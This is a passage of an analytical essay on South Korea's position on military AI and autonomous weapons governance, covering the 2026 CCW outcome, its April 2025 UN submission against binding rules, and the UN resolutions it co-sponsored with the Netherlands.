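In September 2026, the Group finished its work by agreeing on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons systems, which its members had failed to do for a decade (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Geo News, 2026). But Løvold, who follows the talks for the organisation Lex International, called the Group's report heavily watered down.

The Review Conference in November then had to decide what to do with it. A clear majority of states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98 halfway through the week.

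Løvold describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", which over the following hours became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding "elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. That left only the two-year agreement to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided legal force.

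Earlier in the week, delegates had also argued over whether a protocol should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". South Korea and its partners took a similar approach in 2023. But Løvold attributes the weakening of the text to the United States and Russia and does not mention South Korea.

No South Korean statement from the conference has been found, so it is unclear whether South Korea was one of the 98. The conference decided by consensus, so South Korea evidently did not block the final wording, but governments that wanted far more did not block it either.

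### The dispute over consensus

Campaigners blame the rule itself. In 2024, Stop Killer Robots called for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". After the Review Conference, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said armies were already using the technology and argued that delay puts civilians at risk. Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to address it elsewhere.

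The best argument against a treaty is that it would bind only the states that join it. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions went outside the CCW to write treaties, but the United States, Russia, China and South Korea joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise fail to bind the armies most likely to use them. Supporters reply that a ban can still put pressure on states outside it by making a weapon disreputable and harder to buy or sell.

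The 2026 outcome weakens the case for staying in Geneva. A consensus forum keeps Russia in the talks, but this is valuable only if Russia might eventually accept some limits. Russia told the UN in 2024 that it saw "no convincing grounds" for new ones. It also called the CCW the best framework for the subject and praised its consensus rule.

South Korea defended the same forum for a different reason. It wanted the Group to agree on prohibitions and regulations, and it asked for patience with the process even though Russia could stop it at any time. In both of its working papers, South Korea also condemned Russia's "illegal war of aggression against Ukraine" and urged Russia to respect the CCW.

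## Why did South Korea prefer voluntary norms to a treaty on military AI?

In April 2025 South Korea told the UN that legally binding rules on military AI would be "premature", because governments had not yet agreed on what responsible use of the technology means. It did not rule out a later treaty, but it did not explain how to judge when binding rules would be appropriate.

### The submission of April 2025

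In early 2025 the UN asked governments for their views on military AI, excluding autonomous weapons, which had their own talks in Geneva. South Korea's reply, dated 11 April 2025, is in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Cho remained foreign minister for another three months, so this was policy under him, but the reply is in the state's name and nothing in it indicates how much he shaped it.

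South Korea argued against binding rules on the grounds that AI changes quickly and governance has to be flexible enough to keep up. It wrote that governments should weigh the benefits along with the risks, since a debate that is too "risk-centric or restrictive" may stifle innovation and obscure what AI could do for peace. It also said that the world is only beginning to understand the effects of military AI, and that states have no shared idea of what makes it responsible. South Korea concluded that it was too early to define the path of governance narrowly or to establish "legally binding instruments or norms". It wanted talks to continue and governance to develop incrementally.

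When South Korea called "legally binding" instruments and norms premature, it almost certainly meant binding norms, not norms of any kind. The wording is ambiguous, but in the same text South Korea supports work on "international normative frameworks" and praises REAIM as a forum where principles take shape. Russia did object to voluntary norms. In its reply, dated a day earlier, it called even discussions of norms for "responsible" use premature and said that the concept rested on criteria unknown to international law.

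Military AI changes quickly, which is a good reason to keep technical details out of a treaty. A required error rate, for example, might be out of date before enough states had ratified the treaty. The pace of change is a weaker reason to avoid general duties, because South Korea itself holds that international humanitarian law applies to military AI, and most of that law is much older than the technology.

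Whether a treaty would hinder innovation depends on what it covers. South Korea's examples of useful AI include software that helps commanders notice civilians, tools for nuclear inspectors, and ceasefire monitoring. It has also launched a "smart camp" pilot project with its unit in the UN peacekeeping mission in South Sudan. Governments could restrict AI in targeting without affecting the inspectors' tools or the camp project.

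The lack of a shared understanding is the strongest part of the case for voluntary norms. Suppose a treaty required a human to decide on every strike that an AI tool recommends. An officer who receives 80 recommendations an hour has 45 seconds to approve or reject each one. One government might call this a human decision and another a rubber stamp. If both signed the treaty without settling the point, they would have agreed on its wording but not on what it required in practice. Still, the law of war has long used open standards like this. It forbids excessive civilian harm without giving a figure, and South Korea was willing to build on that standard in the draft articles it sponsored in Geneva.

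### When would a treaty stop being premature?

South Korea named one condition for a treaty, a "common and shared understanding" of responsible military AI, but did not say how to judge whether states had reached it. How soon they could reach it depends on which states have to agree. A large majority of governments might agree on some basic principles fairly soon, but if every major military power has to agree, Russia can postpone a treaty indefinitely by continuing to reject the word "responsible".

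The Geneva talks are a discouraging precedent for a treaty on military AI. States needed about a decade to agree on a text defining autonomous weapons, and two months later they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Military AI is a much broader subject, so defining it may take longer and resolve fewer disagreements.

Agreement on a principle may not be enough to produce a treaty either. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, though all three had supported the Blueprint's clause on human control of nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the wording rather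 than the idea. But if governments that share a principle won't vote for it in a non-binding resolution, lack of understanding is probably not the main obstacle to a treaty.

South Korea's objection is more convincing against a single treaty on all military AI, which would have to cover everything from logistics to targeting, than against a narrow rule. In the same submission, South Korea called human control over nuclear decisions "crucial", but it didn't explain why states would have to agree on the rest of military AI before making that rule binding.

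### The resolutions at the UN

South Korea tried to build the shared understanding that it said was missing. In autumn 2024, with Cho as minister, it and the Netherlands introduced a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Member states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and they asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report back. The United States voted in favour.

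South Korea answered this request in April 2025. The UN received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*. The year before, 73 states had replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons. The difference supports South Korea's claim that many governments were at an early stage, since most had no position they were ready to send.

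The Secretary-General wanted to move faster than South Korea did, and recommended that states take concrete steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI at the Assembly's next session. South Korea and the Netherlands proposed only a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate explained that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national approaches. In *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*, Kim (2025) introduced the proposal for South Korea and called the exchange part of a "step-by-step process".

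This second resolution had 66 co-sponsors besides the two lead countries. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 to five, with five abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). China, which had refused to support the Blueprint, neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

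The United States' *Explanation of vote* argued that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and "stifle innovation". South Korea had used almost the same words in April to argue against restrictive governance, but the United States was now using them against a South Korean resolution that imposed no restrictions. The statement added that the United States welcomed discussion of the subject outside the UN.

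The exchange took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Most agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next.

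On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third South Korean and Dutch resolution, with 171 states in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). In two years the process had moved from written views to an informal meeting to plans for a more organised one. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think it could become a permanent forum that brings the scattered initiatives together, but they expect this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant.

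### Arguments for and against going slowly

The main practical argument for South Korea's approach is that ambitious texts drive governments away. Giacomo Persi Paoli heads the security and technology programme at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. After the Seoul summit, he warned that going "too fast, too soon" would create a very high risk that many countries would not want to engage, according to Lee. He was talking about the voluntary Blueprint, so a treaty would presumably carry a greater risk.

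Later events partly support him. The more concrete text at A Coruña drew fewer supporters than the Blueprint, although tension between Washington and its European allies also played a part. The cautious UN resolutions kept very broad support. But moving slowly didn't keep the United States' support or gain Russia's.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, argued in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the Blueprint would achieve little unless governments committed resources to it. He suggested working groups, each led by one of the summit's five co-hosts, and funding for regional efforts, which smaller countries might find easier to accept than a global institution.

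Harjani thought a binding agreement might never come, and that much would then depend on whether forums such as REAIM could entrench norms. He was not arguing for a treaty, and one of his examples even suggests that legal force matters less than states' capacity to comply. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Harjani wrote that only a few countries have the capacity to do this, and that the Protocol does not define how they should. AI makes the task harder because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a physical weapon that inspectors can count. A new treaty could have the same problem if nobody paid for the lawyers and engineers.

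A more direct objection is that states may not comply with voluntary norms. Experts told The Japan Times that there was no guarantee the Blueprint's supporters would follow it, because it is not binding and AI offers military advantages. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, acknowledged in Seoul that non-compliance was a "complicated dilemma". A newly elected government can also drop a voluntary norm without formally withdrawing from it.

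Treaties are harder to abandon than voluntary norms, but governments do leave them. In late 2025 the UN noted reports that several countries intended to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

South Korea treated rapid technological change as a reason not to fix rules too soon, but it is an equally good reason to hurry, because armies will otherwise settle their own habits before diplomats agree on what is responsible. In October 2025 Song himself observed that technology advances faster than policy frameworks can handle, according to HCSS, a Dutch research centre. At the Geneva exchange the following June, participants heard about the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

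### Cho and the Geneva Conventions

Cho sounded more impatient than his ministry had in its submission. In his opening speech at the Seoul summit, he noted that states had adopted the Geneva Conventions 75 years earlier. He called this an inspirational example of what countries can achieve when united by a common purpose, but regretted that the Conventions had come only after world wars that killed countless people. He wanted governments to develop norms for military AI with the same unity, "before our time is up".

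Cho praised the unity behind the Conventions, which are binding treaties, but said nothing about copying their legal form. He asked for "norms", a word that covers both binding and voluntary standards, so the speech doesn't show that he was calling for a treaty.

The comparison is still awkward for the position South Korea sent to the UN seven months later. Cho regretted that the law had come too late in 1949. Waiting for a shared understanding risks repeating that mistake, since states may not reach one until after a disaster. The history does offer some support for gradual progress, because the 1949 Conventions revised and extended treaties going back to 1864. But every one of those steps was binding, so they are a poor precedent for postponing the first treaty.

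### North Korea, the alliance and the arms industry

In its April 2025 submission, South Korea did not cite North Korea or the US-South Korea alliance as a reason for its position, so any link to those interests is an inference.

South Korea's diplomats certainly had North Korea in mind. In its speech introducing the 2024 resolution, South Korea also warned that stolen cryptocurrency was financing illegal nuclear programmes, and cited the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. In April 2025 it called for controls to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors". A treaty would do little to restrain North Korea if it refused to join, and it voted against even the non-binding resolution in 2025. South Korea could then be bound by limits that its main adversary had not accepted. That would be an understandable reason to avoid a treaty, though it may not have been the actual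 one.

The US alliance explains less of South Korea's preference for voluntary norms. That preference matched American policy in 2023 and 2024, when Washington was promoting its own Political Declaration. But after the United States turned against the UN resolution, South Korea tabled another one the next year. It would probably have dropped the resolution if it had simply been following its ally.

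The commercial interest was visible at the summit. HD Hyundai, a South Korean shipbuilder, exhibited a model of Tenebris, a 14-tonne unmanned vessel for reconnaissance near enemy lines that it was developing with the US software company Palantir. The Korea Times' *HD Hyundai showcases USV technology at REAIM Summit* (2024) includes a company photograph of Cho and the defence minister examining the model. HD Hyundai wanted to show the quality of Korean naval ships to the more than 90 countries attending. Korea Aerospace Industries and the state's Agency for Defense Development exhibited unmanned combat systems for air and land.

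South Korea's armed forces were preparing to use more AI. The defence ministry set up a high-level committee on data and AI in 2024 and an AI policy team in 2025. The government also displayed unmanned weapons at the summit it hosted on responsible AI. Its interest in these weapons gave it an obvious reason to worry about restrictive rules, though there is no evidence here that manufacturers or generals influenced the submission.

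### Policy after Cho

The position was mostly not Cho's own. Park Jin had committed South Korea to the REAIM process before him, and other officials used similar language while Cho was minister. In May 2025, Vice Minister Cho Koo-rae said that countries should form norms from a "comprehensive and balanced perspective", according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025).

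The next government kept the policy. President Lee Jae-myung chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, two months after Cho left office. His language was more dramatic than the submission's. He said that if AI ever led to human extinction, the reason would probably be a failure to create universal norms to match the scale of the change. But he still proposed the principle of "responsible use", and he listed the 2024 resolution and the REAIM summit among South Korea's achievements, as The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate* records. Six weeks later, Kim introduced the second resolution with Lee's image of an AI era in which light and shadow coexist.

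Neither Lee nor Kim repeated the claim that binding rules were premature, but they didn't call for a treaty either, and in 2026 South Korea was still proposing further discussion. Cho's clearest personal contribution was the comparison with the Geneva Conventions. His successors kept the gradual process but did not take up his warning about acting too late.
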